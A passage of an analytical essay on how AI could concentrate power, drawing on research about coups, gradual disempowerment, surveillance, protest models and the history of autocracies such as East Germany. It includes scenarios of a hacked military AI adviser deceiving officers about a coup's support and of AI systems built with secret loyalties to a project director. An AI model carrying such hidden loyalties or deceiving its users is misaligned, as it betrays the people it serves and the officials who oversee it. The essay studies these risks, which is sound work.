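The landslides require AI to persuade voters on a scale that experiments can only partly test. By the last step, the leader may need to persuade far fewer people. Coups often succeed because potential opponents think the outcome is already certain. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells all its users at once that the coup has broad support. Deceiving a few thousand officers could matter more than convincing millions of voters if human soldiers still control the weapons, but a leader who controls the weapons directly doesn't need to do either. His opponents have their best chance early on, when a court can still block the new agency and voters can still deny him a majority.

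### Losing control without a plotter

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to want power over anyone else. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, a ministry because AI is cheaper, works at night and takes no bribes, and a government because it fears falling behind other countries. People who hand over decisions eventually replace those who refuse. Life may even improve in many ways, with less crime and better public services.

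In a hypothetical case, a housing ministry uses AI to decide who gets a flat, and later to draft the rules and hear appeals. The parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry uses a similar system to summarise its reports, and so do the journalists who cover it. Voters who dislike the results elect a new government in a fair election. The new minister asks for an explanation of the rules, receives 4,000 pages and needs AI to read them. She is free to change anything, but she can't tell what would happen if she did, so she changes very little and the election has almost no effect on housing policy.

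The public could lose its other means of pressure in the same way. A police force might buy a system to prevent crime and find that it also predicts protests, which officers could then break up before they have any effect.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can simply move the problem. Suppose voters respond to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This keeps people out of poverty, but a state that once depended on their taxes no longer does, and they now depend on its payments. Likewise, a state powerful enough to protect people from AI-made propaganda would have more control over what they read.

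Hadshar is also concerned about inequality. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she said that AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants 10,000 more skilled workers today has to find people willing to do the job and organise them. With AI, he could run as many copies of an AI worker as his computers could handle. Hadshar imagines that American elections continue, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies, so the winners are people those companies like. In her scenario, candidates compete over who will give the most to voters without jobs, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

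Hadshar also expects people to rely on AI to filter the news, because too much would be happening for anyone to follow. Judges and journalists would need such filters too, and she told Qureshi that groups like these may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole. A slightly biased filter might do more harm than a terrible one, which people would stop using. She finds all this more worrying when powerful people pursue it deliberately, and she thinks they probably will.

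Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening. In a bank run, for example, customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down, even if its finances were sound. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise strike, vote or riot long before it does.

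The timing of this resistance matters because workers who strike while the economy still needs them may win laws that outlast their bargaining power, whereas a strike after automation would cost employers little. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to struggle because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. They propose tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures could give people some idea of how much leverage they have left, though not of who will win.

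### Why self-government needs privacy

Before people can vote or strike together, they have to work out what they think and find others who agree. Privacy helps with both. The secret ballot is a familiar example. If nobody can prove how they voted, a landlord can't punish tenants for supporting the wrong party, and a vote buyer can't check that he got what he paid for. Without this protection, even an honest count might not show what voters wanted.

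The American legal scholar Neil Richards makes a similar argument about the stages before a vote. In *Intellectual Privacy* (2015), he argues that people need protection from surveillance and interference while they read, think and talk to those they trust. A nurse who suspects that her hospital is hiding deaths may be wrong, so she needs to look up the figures and ask a few colleagues before she accuses anyone. If she thinks the hospital will see her searches, she may never find out whether she is right, and the public may miss a warning without knowing it.

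The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that personal data gives its holders power to predict and influence people. She also regards privacy as collective, because data about one person reveals things about others. If thirty tenants agree to keep their association secret, one of them may still give away most of the membership list by letting an app copy her phone contacts, even if the others refuse to share theirs.

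Keeping secrets off the internet is not enough to protect people. Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) extends his warning about unspoken disagreement to the innermost details of every citizen's life. A government that could predict most people's votes from their purchases and friendships would have bypassed the secret ballot.

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom implies that people lose something when their government can spy on them, even if it chooses not to. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere with him at any time. He calls this *domination*, and thinks people are free only when nobody has such unchecked power over them. In *A republican account of the value of privacy* (2015), Andrew Roberts applies the idea to surveillance, arguing that a loss of privacy can give others this kind of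 power. On this view, a state that can search everyone's messages whenever it likes dominates its people, even if its officials are decent and have never run a search.

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold a rival view, that freedom depends on how likely interference is. By that standard, an archive of messages that nobody will ever open does no harm. But archives can outlast the governments that build them, so a small risk of misuse can grow while nothing appears to be wrong. If, to use an invented figure, each election had a 5 per cent chance of bringing in leaders willing to misuse the archive, the chance of this happening at least once in ten elections would be about 40 per cent.

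Pettit argues that power doesn't dominate people if they can effectively control it. Without this condition, his view would count every unused power as domination. Any country with an army could suffer a coup, but most people don't think this alone makes them unfree. Control over surveillance depends on who can start a search, whether someone independent must approve it, and whether its target can find out and object. AI can weaken this control before anyone runs a search by replacing the many analysts who might have refused or talked to a newspaper, though this loss is far short of a catastrophe.

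Privacy can also protect people who are planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to log and review how people, including senior executives, use their most powerful systems. Such monitoring is compatible with privacy for ordinary citizens if scrutiny increases with power, so that a chief executive's orders to a million AI workers are reviewed more closely than a nurse's search history. But a government could misuse the monitoring by labelling its critics as plotters.

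### Amodei's case for arming democracies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he most fears would abuse AI. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. Amodei admits that it is somewhat awkward to warn about AI companies while running one, but says they could use their products to brainwash their enormous numbers of users.

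Amodei concludes that democracies must stay ahead in AI. He argues that a country could defend itself against AI-controlled drones or hackers only with comparably powerful AI, and that catching up might be hard because each generation of AI can help build the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression at home.

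Amodei has a commercial interest in some of this, because Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and could benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Quartz reads his January essay partly as a positioning statement by someone helping to lead the gold rush he describes. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as an external force when leaders like him choose to take part in it. His argument may still be right, but it would be more convincing if people who don't sell AI reached the same conclusion.

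A coalition powerful enough to contain every autocracy could itself become dangerous. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could begin with a coalition agreement among most of the world's powers. Amodei recognises part of this problem, noting that safeguards against turning soldiers and spies on their own population are already eroding in some democracies, and that AI tools need so few operators that a government might evade the remaining ones. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and propaganda completely, but his plan depends on the coalition's most powerful members obeying that rule.

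### Whether rivals would keep one another in check

If several countries and companies have similar AI, none can easily overpower the others, and each has a reason to stop anyone who tries. But competition between states may do little to protect people from their own governments. Amodei fears a world like that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several autocratic blocs cannot conquer one another, and each represses a population that has no powerful AI of its own. Competing companies offer better protection if they supply legislatures, courts and opposition parties as well as presidents, but much less if they all take orders from the same government.

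The same technology could also help people resist. Citizens could use AI to check official claims or find others with the same complaint, and Hadshar told Qureshi that easier coordination might make the majority much more powerful than it has been. She added that a tool for coordinating citizens would also help people coordinate a coup. Even if both sides had access to the same model, a president with a thousand times as much computing power as his opponents could run a thousand investigations for each of theirs. But the opposition might need only one good investigation to expose him, provided that independent courts and newspapers could still act on it.

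Fear of a coup can push people towards concentrating power. A president who thinks a company's boss might build a secretly loyal army has a strong reason to take over the company. The boss, who fears what the president would do with the company, has a reason to build secret loyalties into its models first. Davidson and colleagues imagine a scenario in 2030 in which the US government centralises AI development to protect national security. The project's director fears that Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

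Protecting against one group can also make another more dangerous. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that tests for secret loyalties might prevent a company from staging a coup, but might stop a well-meaning company from disabling AI that a government was abusing. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Wider access would make a coup harder, but it could put dangerous systems within reach of terrorists.

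Some sceptics doubt that AI will change society quickly enough for any of this to happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also expect people to remain in control. If they are right, no army will replace its soldiers with AI between one election and the next, and courts, unions and legislatures will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted people or organisations would itself concentrate power.

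*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues almost the opposite, that AI researchers could pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade while human decisions and institutions lagged behind. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Amodei writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This shows that one industry can adopt AI very quickly, but these companies build the technology themselves, and an army or a tax office may take much longer.

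AI that changes society slowly can still be useful to a repressive government, and Narayanan and Kapoor count mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the risks that deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology. A tax office that prosecutes only the president's opponents needs software that can read a tax return and officials willing to go along, but it doesn't need robots or superhuman strategists.

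## Formal models of protest, repression and information

A tax office that prosecutes only the president's opponents also affects people it never contacts. They have to guess whether others will object, because objecting alone is much more dangerous than objecting in a large crowd. Sociologists and economists have modeled this guessing mathematically. Their models leave out most of politics, but they make it easier to see where better surveillance or propaganda would help a ruler and where it wouldn't.

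### Who goes first

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must have joined a protest before that person will join too. A student with little to lose might have a threshold of 3, and a civil servant with a mortgage one of 80. The paper is mostly about riots, but it also applies the idea to strikes, voting and leaving boring lectures.

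In a square of 100 people, one has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are protesting. If the police detain the first person beforehand, nobody starts. The other 99 are just as unhappy as before, but each is waiting for somebody else. Granovetter makes an even smaller change, replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, and the protest stops at one person. He imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

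In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people protesting at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The protest stops growing at an *equilibrium*, where *r* = *F*(*r*), because everyone whose threshold it has reached has already joined. Granovetter shows how suddenly this equilibrium can move by giving 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people end up rioting until the standard deviation of the thresholds passes about 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. A secret police force that knew the average level of discontent exactly would still not know whether a few people or nearly all of them would riot.

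Detaining one person works so well in the square because the police know whom to detain and have to do it only once. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of a city's people have a threshold of zero, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of these crowds will contain nobody willing to start. If the police lock up nine in ten of the potential starters, that share rises to about 90 per cent. But if ten crowds gather over a summer, the chance that at least one includes a starter is still almost two in three, so it is much harder for early arrests to keep starters out of every crowd than out of a single one.

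The model also assumes that people never act on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replace the fixed threshold with a probability of protesting:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>m(T − L)</sup>)

*T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already protesting, and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko use, someone with a threshold of 1 has a 45 per cent chance of protesting when nobody else is, and someone with a threshold of 10 has a 12 per cent chance. So with the original instigator in custody, about three of the other 99 people would be expected to protest in the first round, and the chance that none would is only about 2 per cent. These people can also stop protesting, so a mass protest isn't guaranteed. But a ruler who relies on early arrests would have to find people who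 had no plan to start a protest.

### Hidden opinions

People's thresholds depend partly on what they think of their government, which they may be hiding. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models this preference falsification. Each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition, whichever gives them more total satisfaction. That satisfaction comes partly from reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments for taking a side, and partly from being honest about their views. The reputational part improves as the side gains supporters. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so the hope of a better government doesn't affect their choice.

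A man who hates the regime may therefore cheer for it as long as the opposition looks small. Kuran describes three societies that look the same to an observer because nobody opposes the government in public. In the first, if people expect fewer than 20 per cent to oppose it, even fewer do, and expectations fall back to zero. If some event makes them expect more than 20 per cent, more people speak out than expected, which encourages others until the whole population has changed sides. In the second, the tipping point is 50 per cent and the opposition ends up with 80 per cent. In the third, no change in expectations could start a revolution. Kuran measures *revolutionary potential* as the size of the possible shift minus the size of the push needed to start it, which gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0 for the three societies.

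This would explain why revolutions surprise even people with excellent information. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), which predicts that revolutions will go on surprising the world. His theory is hard to test, though, because it fits whether a quiet country collapses or stays quiet. To predict which will happen, someone would have to measure the opinions that people are hiding.

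Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that nobody would have trouble predicting such upheavals if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. Surveillance that could infer private opinions would come close to this, but only the ruler could read them. He could see, for example, that 60 per cent of miners were ready to turn against him, and he could raise their pay while each miner still thought he was almost alone. The ruler's opponents have to make this discontent known to the public. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to change people's beliefs about how widespread anti-government feeling is.

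But Kuran's remark is probably too optimistic about prediction. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, two crowds with nearly the same preferences behave very differently. A ruler who knew everyone's preferences would know he was in danger, but not necessarily whether the next small protest would stop at six people or spread to the whole city.

### When better communication helps the ruler

Propaganda can keep people at home by convincing them that an uprising would fail, even if it doesn't make them like the government. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that falls if enough citizens rise up. The regime knows how strong it is, but citizens receive imperfect information about its strength. The regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger, and citizens know that it has a reason to do this.

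Edmond's 2007 draft of the paper states the key condition, which is that propaganda improves the regime's chances of survival if citizens receive sufficiently precise information. This is surprising, because precise information might be expected to expose a lie. Suppose that a government falls if more than 40 per cent of citizens turn out to protest, and that each citizen turns out if their own report of its strength is below 50 on a scale of 100. Its true strength is 45. If reports are precise, they all fall between 44 and 46, and everyone turns out. Propaganda that adds 7 points moves every report above 50, and everyone stays at home. If reports are vague and spread evenly from 15 to 75, 58 per cent of citizens turn out without propaganda. The same 7 points reduce this only to 47 per cent, which is still enough to bring the government down.

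Sensible citizens would discount what they heard and change their cut-off from 50, but they can't work out exactly how much to subtract. That depends on the regime's strength, which is what they were trying to find out. A government close to falling has the most to gain from exaggerating, while a very strong one hardly needs to and a hopeless one has little reason to try. In a companion paper, *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (2007), Edmond likewise finds that the regime is more likely to survive once the underlying quality of information is high enough.

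The public benefits more when better communication adds sources than when it makes existing sources more precise. Each new newspaper or broadcaster gives citizens more information, but it also gives the ruler another outlet to bribe, threaten or imitate. In Edmond's 2013 model, more sources make the regime easier to overthrow unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling them. A million people with phones may be harder to control than three television stations, but if they all post on one platform, a single order to its owner may be enough. AI could also create economies of scale, since writing a million different false posts would cost little more per post than writing one. AI would help the ruler much less if people learned to ignore posts from strangers, because he would be paying to manipulate sources nobody used.

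### Getting people to shun dissidents

A ruler can also deter dissent by leaving the punishment to neighbours, employers and friends. *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2021) shows how in a model of social ratings, which are scores that summarise a person's behaviour for others to see. People in the model care about their reputations because a good one brings better partners, such as colleagues, tenants or friends. In the online appendix, people end up with partners whose reputations match their own, because people with better reputations reject them.

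In Tirole's 2020 draft, a state combines political loyalty and ordinary good conduct in a single score. If the state published only a list of its critics, many people would ignore it, and some would admire those on it. But suppose 100 people in a town have low scores, 80 because they don't pay their debts and 20 because they criticised the government. A landlord with no interest in politics will still turn all of them away, because four out of five would be bad tenants. The critics are refused housing without any police involvement. Tirole describes this as control without brutal repression or misinformation, since the landlord is acting on accurate information.

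The state can go further by lowering people's scores when they associate with someone whose score is low. A dissident's friends then have a reason to drop her, even if they agree with her. Tirole argues that this strengthens control but destroys the social fabric. Breaking up friendships could also stop a protest from spreading. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent stands in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. He knows 20 of them, 15 of whom have joined in, and he gives friends twice as much weight as strangers. To him it seems as if 63 people out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, are rioting, so he joins. If he had dropped those friends to protect his score, he would have seen 48 per cent and stayed out. Friends can also hold people back, and in Granovetter's simulations friendship often stopped a riot that would have spread among strangers.

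According to Tirole, both methods work best in a society with weak ties and a politically docile population. Close neighbours who have watched a woman pay her bills for twenty years already know whether she is reliable, so they don't need a score. If the number of critics in the town rose from 20 to 320 while the number of bad payers stayed at 80, only one low scorer in five would be a bad tenant, and the landlord would learn much less from the score. He would also learn much less from it if a bank offered him a separate record of rent payments. A state that wanted to use ratings this way would have to keep such alternatives off the market and act before dissent became common.

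Collecting the data is unlikely to be the obstacle. In a lecture, *Privacy and the Control of Citizens* (2022), Tirole said that the cost of learning one more person's preferences and social connections had fallen to zero. He thinks that democratic majorities, private platforms and religious organisations could use the method too, not only dictators.

### What a feared ruler can learn

Ratings and arrests both depend on knowing who is disloyal, but fear makes people hide their disloyalty. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression can therefore leave a ruler less secure, a problem he called the *dictator's dilemma*. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*. When repression is heavy enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. He must decide whether to deploy his security forces without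 knowing whether the threat is real. The uncertainty also has some advantages for him, because his opponents don't know how many supporters they have.

Officials may be no better informed than the ruler, or may withhold what they know. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a ruler who reduces immediate threats through repression but has more to lose if he falls. He therefore appoints loyal officials rather than competent ones, makes worse decisions, and ends up in an information bubble. AI may not solve this problem, because people choose its data and decide which of its results reach the ruler, and they may still worry that reporting bad news will harm their careers.

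Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI may make the bubble worse. Suppose a minister is convinced trouble comes from a northern province and sends most of his investigators there. They find most of their offenders there because that is where they are looking. Software trained on their files then rates northerners as dangerous, so the minister sends more investigators. In a democracy, a newspaper or court might point out the mistake, but in a dictatorship doing so could mean accusing the minister of incompetence. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to research by the political scientist Eddie Yang as better evidence for a similar conclusion.

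*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (Yang, 2025) describes an "authoritarian data problem": people who fear punishment change what they write, so the data contains less useful information and AI trained on it performs worse. In a hypothetical example, one person in ten opposes the government, and people in both groups post equally often. Before a crackdown, opponents use the word "corruption" in 30 of every 1,000 posts and loyal citizens use it in 3, so a post containing the word has a 53 per cent chance of coming from an opponent. After the crackdown, opponents use it in only 4 of every 1,000 posts, while loyal citizens use it as often as before. The chance falls to 13 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent for a post picked at random. Collecting ten times as many posts would measure these rates more precisely, but the word would still be almost useless for identifying opponents.

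Yang tested the argument with an AI experiment and censorship data from China. He found that the AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, especially in crises, when people began to say what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries can help. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), a *Journal of Democracy* article, Yang concludes that autocracies have an advantage because they can collect such data, while democracies take in data distorted by repression.

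But people can control their words more easily than their movements. A protest organiser who praises the president every day may still have to travel to meetings, pay for banners and phone friends. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that transport networks, payment systems and smart-city projects all supply data for surveillance. Private messages may also show what people leave out of public posts, at least until the senders learn that someone is reading them.

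This reply is strongest for active organisers, because their work leaves traces. It is weaker for the silent majority in Kuran's model. A clerk who hates the government but has never acted on it goes to work, buys food and goes home, much like a clerk who admires it. To train software to tell them apart, the state would need examples of people whose real opinions it already knew, and after years of repression these may be mostly people it has arrested. AI is therefore likely to be better at finding conspirators than at measuring a ruler's popularity. That may be enough for the police, but it would still leave the ruler open to the sudden, unplanned revolutions that Kuran describes.

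Few formal models treat AI surveillance explicitly. One exception, *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026), follows an autocracy over time as it invests in digital surveillance. Gomes varies how authoritarian the regime is and how well surveillance works, and his numerical results include deeply autocratic regimes that survive in the model's long-run steady state. This shows that such an outcome is consistent with his assumptions. Yang expects repression to make surveillance work less well, so a ruler who became more repressive might also make his investment less effective.

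### Ten million false alarms

Even excellent software would have trouble finding a small number of organisers in a large population. Suppose that a country of one billion people contains 10,000 organisers, and that the software correctly flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 organisers and about 10 million other people, so a flagged person would have about a one in a thousand chance of being an organiser. The chance is this low because the *base rate*, the share of organisers in the population, is only one in 100,000.

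Further tests would help a great deal if their mistakes were independent of one another. The following figures assume that each test is as accurate as the first, and that the police keep only people flagged by every test:

| Number of tests | Organisers on the list | Other people on the list | Share who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,900 | 9,999,900 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9,801 | 99,999 | 8.9% |
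| Three | 9,703 | 1,000 | 90.7% |

Three independent tests would nearly solve the problem, but the tests a state could use in practice would often be wrong about the same people. For example, a novelist writing about a strike might read union leaflets, phone the union's officials and attend its meetings. Tests based on her reading, her calls and her movements would all wrongly flag her.

A careful state has to investigate everyone on its list before it punishes them. If one officer spent a day on each person on the first list, the work would take about 45,000 officers a year. A country of a billion people could pay for that, but a day is rarely enough to prove a case in court. The organisers could also carry on for months before anyone reached their files.

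A state that is willing to punish innocent people can skip the investigation. It could dismiss all 10 million people on the list from their jobs or ban them from trains, which would punish 99 per cent of the organisers and 1 per cent of the population. The threat would still deter people from organising, because an organiser would face a 99 per cent chance of punishment and anyone else would face a 1 per cent chance. That gap doesn't depend on how rare organisers are, so the list can still work as a threat even though the low base rate makes it almost worthless as evidence.

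The ruler's mistakes would still hurt him. If each innocent person punished had four close relatives, 40 million more people would have a reason to hate the government. They might not say so, but in Kuran's model a shift in private opinion can let a smaller spark start a revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a "calibration dilemma", in which flagging people on slight suspicion causes a backlash but requiring stronger evidence misses real threats. In the example, requiring stronger evidence might cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent. The state would then punish about 100,000 innocent people instead of 10 million, but 4,000 organisers would remain free. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between tight and loose control, and give China as an example.

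They also argue that fear of such a system depends on people believing it sees everything, according to *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a University of Georgia summary of their research. Mistakes could weaken that belief. If people saw known organisers go free while harmless neighbours lost their jobs, they might conclude that keeping quiet offered little protection and that speaking out was less dangerous than they had thought.

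False alarms may also make the police less reliable. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), also in the *Journal of Democracy*, Lian warns that a ruler's agents can shirk, disobey or change sides. A policeman whose cousin is wrongly flagged knows that the software makes mistakes, and he has his own threshold for refusing to cooperate.

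## The historical record of regimes that watched their people

Rulers tried to watch whole populations long before they had software to help. Political scientists have recorded how most modern autocracies ended, which gives some idea of the threats to rulers that better surveillance might remove.

### How long autocracies last

Any historical record of regimes depends on what counts as one regime. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences them. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists assassinated President Sadat, because Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle. Iran's regime ended when the Shah fled and clerics replaced his whole elite, establishing a new autocracy.

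By this definition, countries with more than a million people had 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the average dictator about seven. The regime survived the dictator's removal about half the time. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy, so a country could remain autocratic for much longer than any one of its regimes lasted.

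Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds since 1789, including democracies. They require less evidence of change than Geddes and colleagues do before recording a new regime. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, whereas Djuve and colleagues record breaks at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

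Some kinds of autocracy have been much more durable than others. According to Geddes and colleagues, military regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of falling in any given year, and monarchies about 2 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, a regime would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Even without AI, a few ruling families have therefore come fairly close to the durability that would count as catastrophic in a large enough country.

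### Which endings surveillance could prevent

*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 essay by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, reports that coups brought down about a third of the 198 autocracies that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests about 16 per cent. Protests have since overtaken coups as a cause of collapse. The shares below are for the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017.

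| How the regime ended | Share | What surveillance could do for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 43% | Expose the opposition's plans and donors; it can't make a defeated ruler's officials keep him in office |
| Protest | 23% | Find organisers; it does less against crowds that nobody organised |
| Coup | About 9% | Find plotters, if the people doing the watching are loyal |
| Everything else, such as invasion, insurgency or insiders changing the rules | About 25% | Find rebels at home; it does little against a foreign army or a ruling group that wants reform |

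Many of the election defeats followed mass protests, so protest matters more than its own row suggests. It is also the ending that has most often led to democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* found that, when individual autocrats left office between 1950 and 2012, democracy followed 45 per cent of exits through revolt but only 10 per cent of those through a successful coup. If a surveillance system stopped revolts but missed coups, rulers would still be insecure, but their replacements would usually be other autocrats.

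Surveillance also doesn't remove some of the conditions that make regimes fragile. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes are more likely to break down in poor countries and in those with slow-growing or shrinking economies. A ruler who learns from the secret police that miners are angry about unpaid wages still needs the money to pay them.

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright believe that digital tools are already helping autocrats last longer. Their essay says that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then. But *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, their working paper from the same year (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), describes the link between digital repression and how long regimes last as relatively small and statistically insignificant. They are more confident that digital repression reduces the risk of protest.

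The decline of military regimes, which tend to be short-lived, is a simpler explanation for at least some of the increase. They made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 per cent by the time Kendall-Taylor and Frantz were writing. That change would have raised the typical lifespan of autocracies even without the internet.

### Watching the people closest to the ruler

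A dictator has good reason to fear his own colleagues. Geddes et al. find that 69 per cent of *personalist* dictators, who concentrate decisions in their own hands, faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that rulers design their security services around the threat they fear most. A ruler who mainly fears a coup splits the services into competing agencies and staffs them from a narrow, trusted group, so that no single chief can overthrow him. But these agencies hoard information and know little about the rest of society. A ruler who mainly fears the public does better with one unified service that recruits widely, although its chief may become dangerous. Greitens finds that fragmented, exclusive services tend to use more violence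 against the public, partly because they are worse at finding their targets.

AI might ease this trade-off by letting a small staff combine the files of several rival agencies, but the ruler would have to trust that staff. An official who could read every general's messages and decide which ones the ruler saw would be better placed to plan a coup than any of the generals.

### Whether it matters when a leader dies

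Caplan's emphasis on succession seems to conflict with Sandberg's estimate, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, that ending ageing would give the average dictator only about four more years. The two claims could both be right because they concern different dictators and different outcomes.

Suppose that a typical dictator has a 10 per cent chance each year of being overthrown and a 4 per cent chance of dying. He can expect to rule for about seven years. If he stopped ageing and faced no other risk of death, he could expect to rule for about ten. Another dictator, who has crushed his rivals, has only a 1 per cent chance each year of being overthrown. He can expect to rule for 20 years with the same risk of dying, and for 100 without it. These numbers are invented, but they show how ending ageing could have a small effect on average and still have an enormous one for the most secure rulers,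 who are the ones Caplan worries about. The example also suggests that surveillance and longer lives would reinforce each other, because removing the risk of death adds more years to a dictator's rule when he is unlikely to be overthrown.

Caplan is also asking what regimes do, whereas Sandberg is asking how long their leaders last. A regime can become far less brutal without ending, so Caplan could be right even though a leader's natural death is the least common of the regime endings that Djuve and colleagues record. Deng Xiaoping came from the same party as Mao, so a dataset that tracks which group holds power would record no change of regime, even though life in China had changed greatly for hundreds of millions of people. Researchers can use such datasets to test whether succession ends regimes, but not whether it makes them less totalitarian.

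### East Germany

East Germany is the best-documented case of a state that tried to watch nearly everyone. Its security service, the Stasi, tapped telephones, opened letters and placed informants in workplaces, churches and families. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues put its regular staff at almost 100,000 by 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and cite estimates of between 500,000 and two million informants. They also give a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, which implies only about 240,000 employees and informants combined. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, working from Stasi files, estimated that there were about 189,000 informants in 1989. The highest estimates may include occasional contacts or people who had stopped informing years earlier.

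The damage from Stasi surveillance outlasted East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares counties that had many informants with counties that had few. The Stasi may have sent more informants to places where people already distrusted the authorities, which would distort a simple comparison. The paper therefore looks at neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office had its own approach to recruitment, so similar towns a few miles apart could have very different numbers of informants.

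"The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance", a study of Stasi spying in East Germany, finds that people in more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less likely to be self-employed. The comparison is valid only if these counties didn't differ from the others in other ways that affected trust and income years later. If it is valid, surveillance can leave a society less able to organise long after the surveillance has ended.

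Despite this distrust, East Germans began to march through Leipzig in September 1989, after Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church. Several thousand marched on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October, and more than 200,000 two weeks later. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

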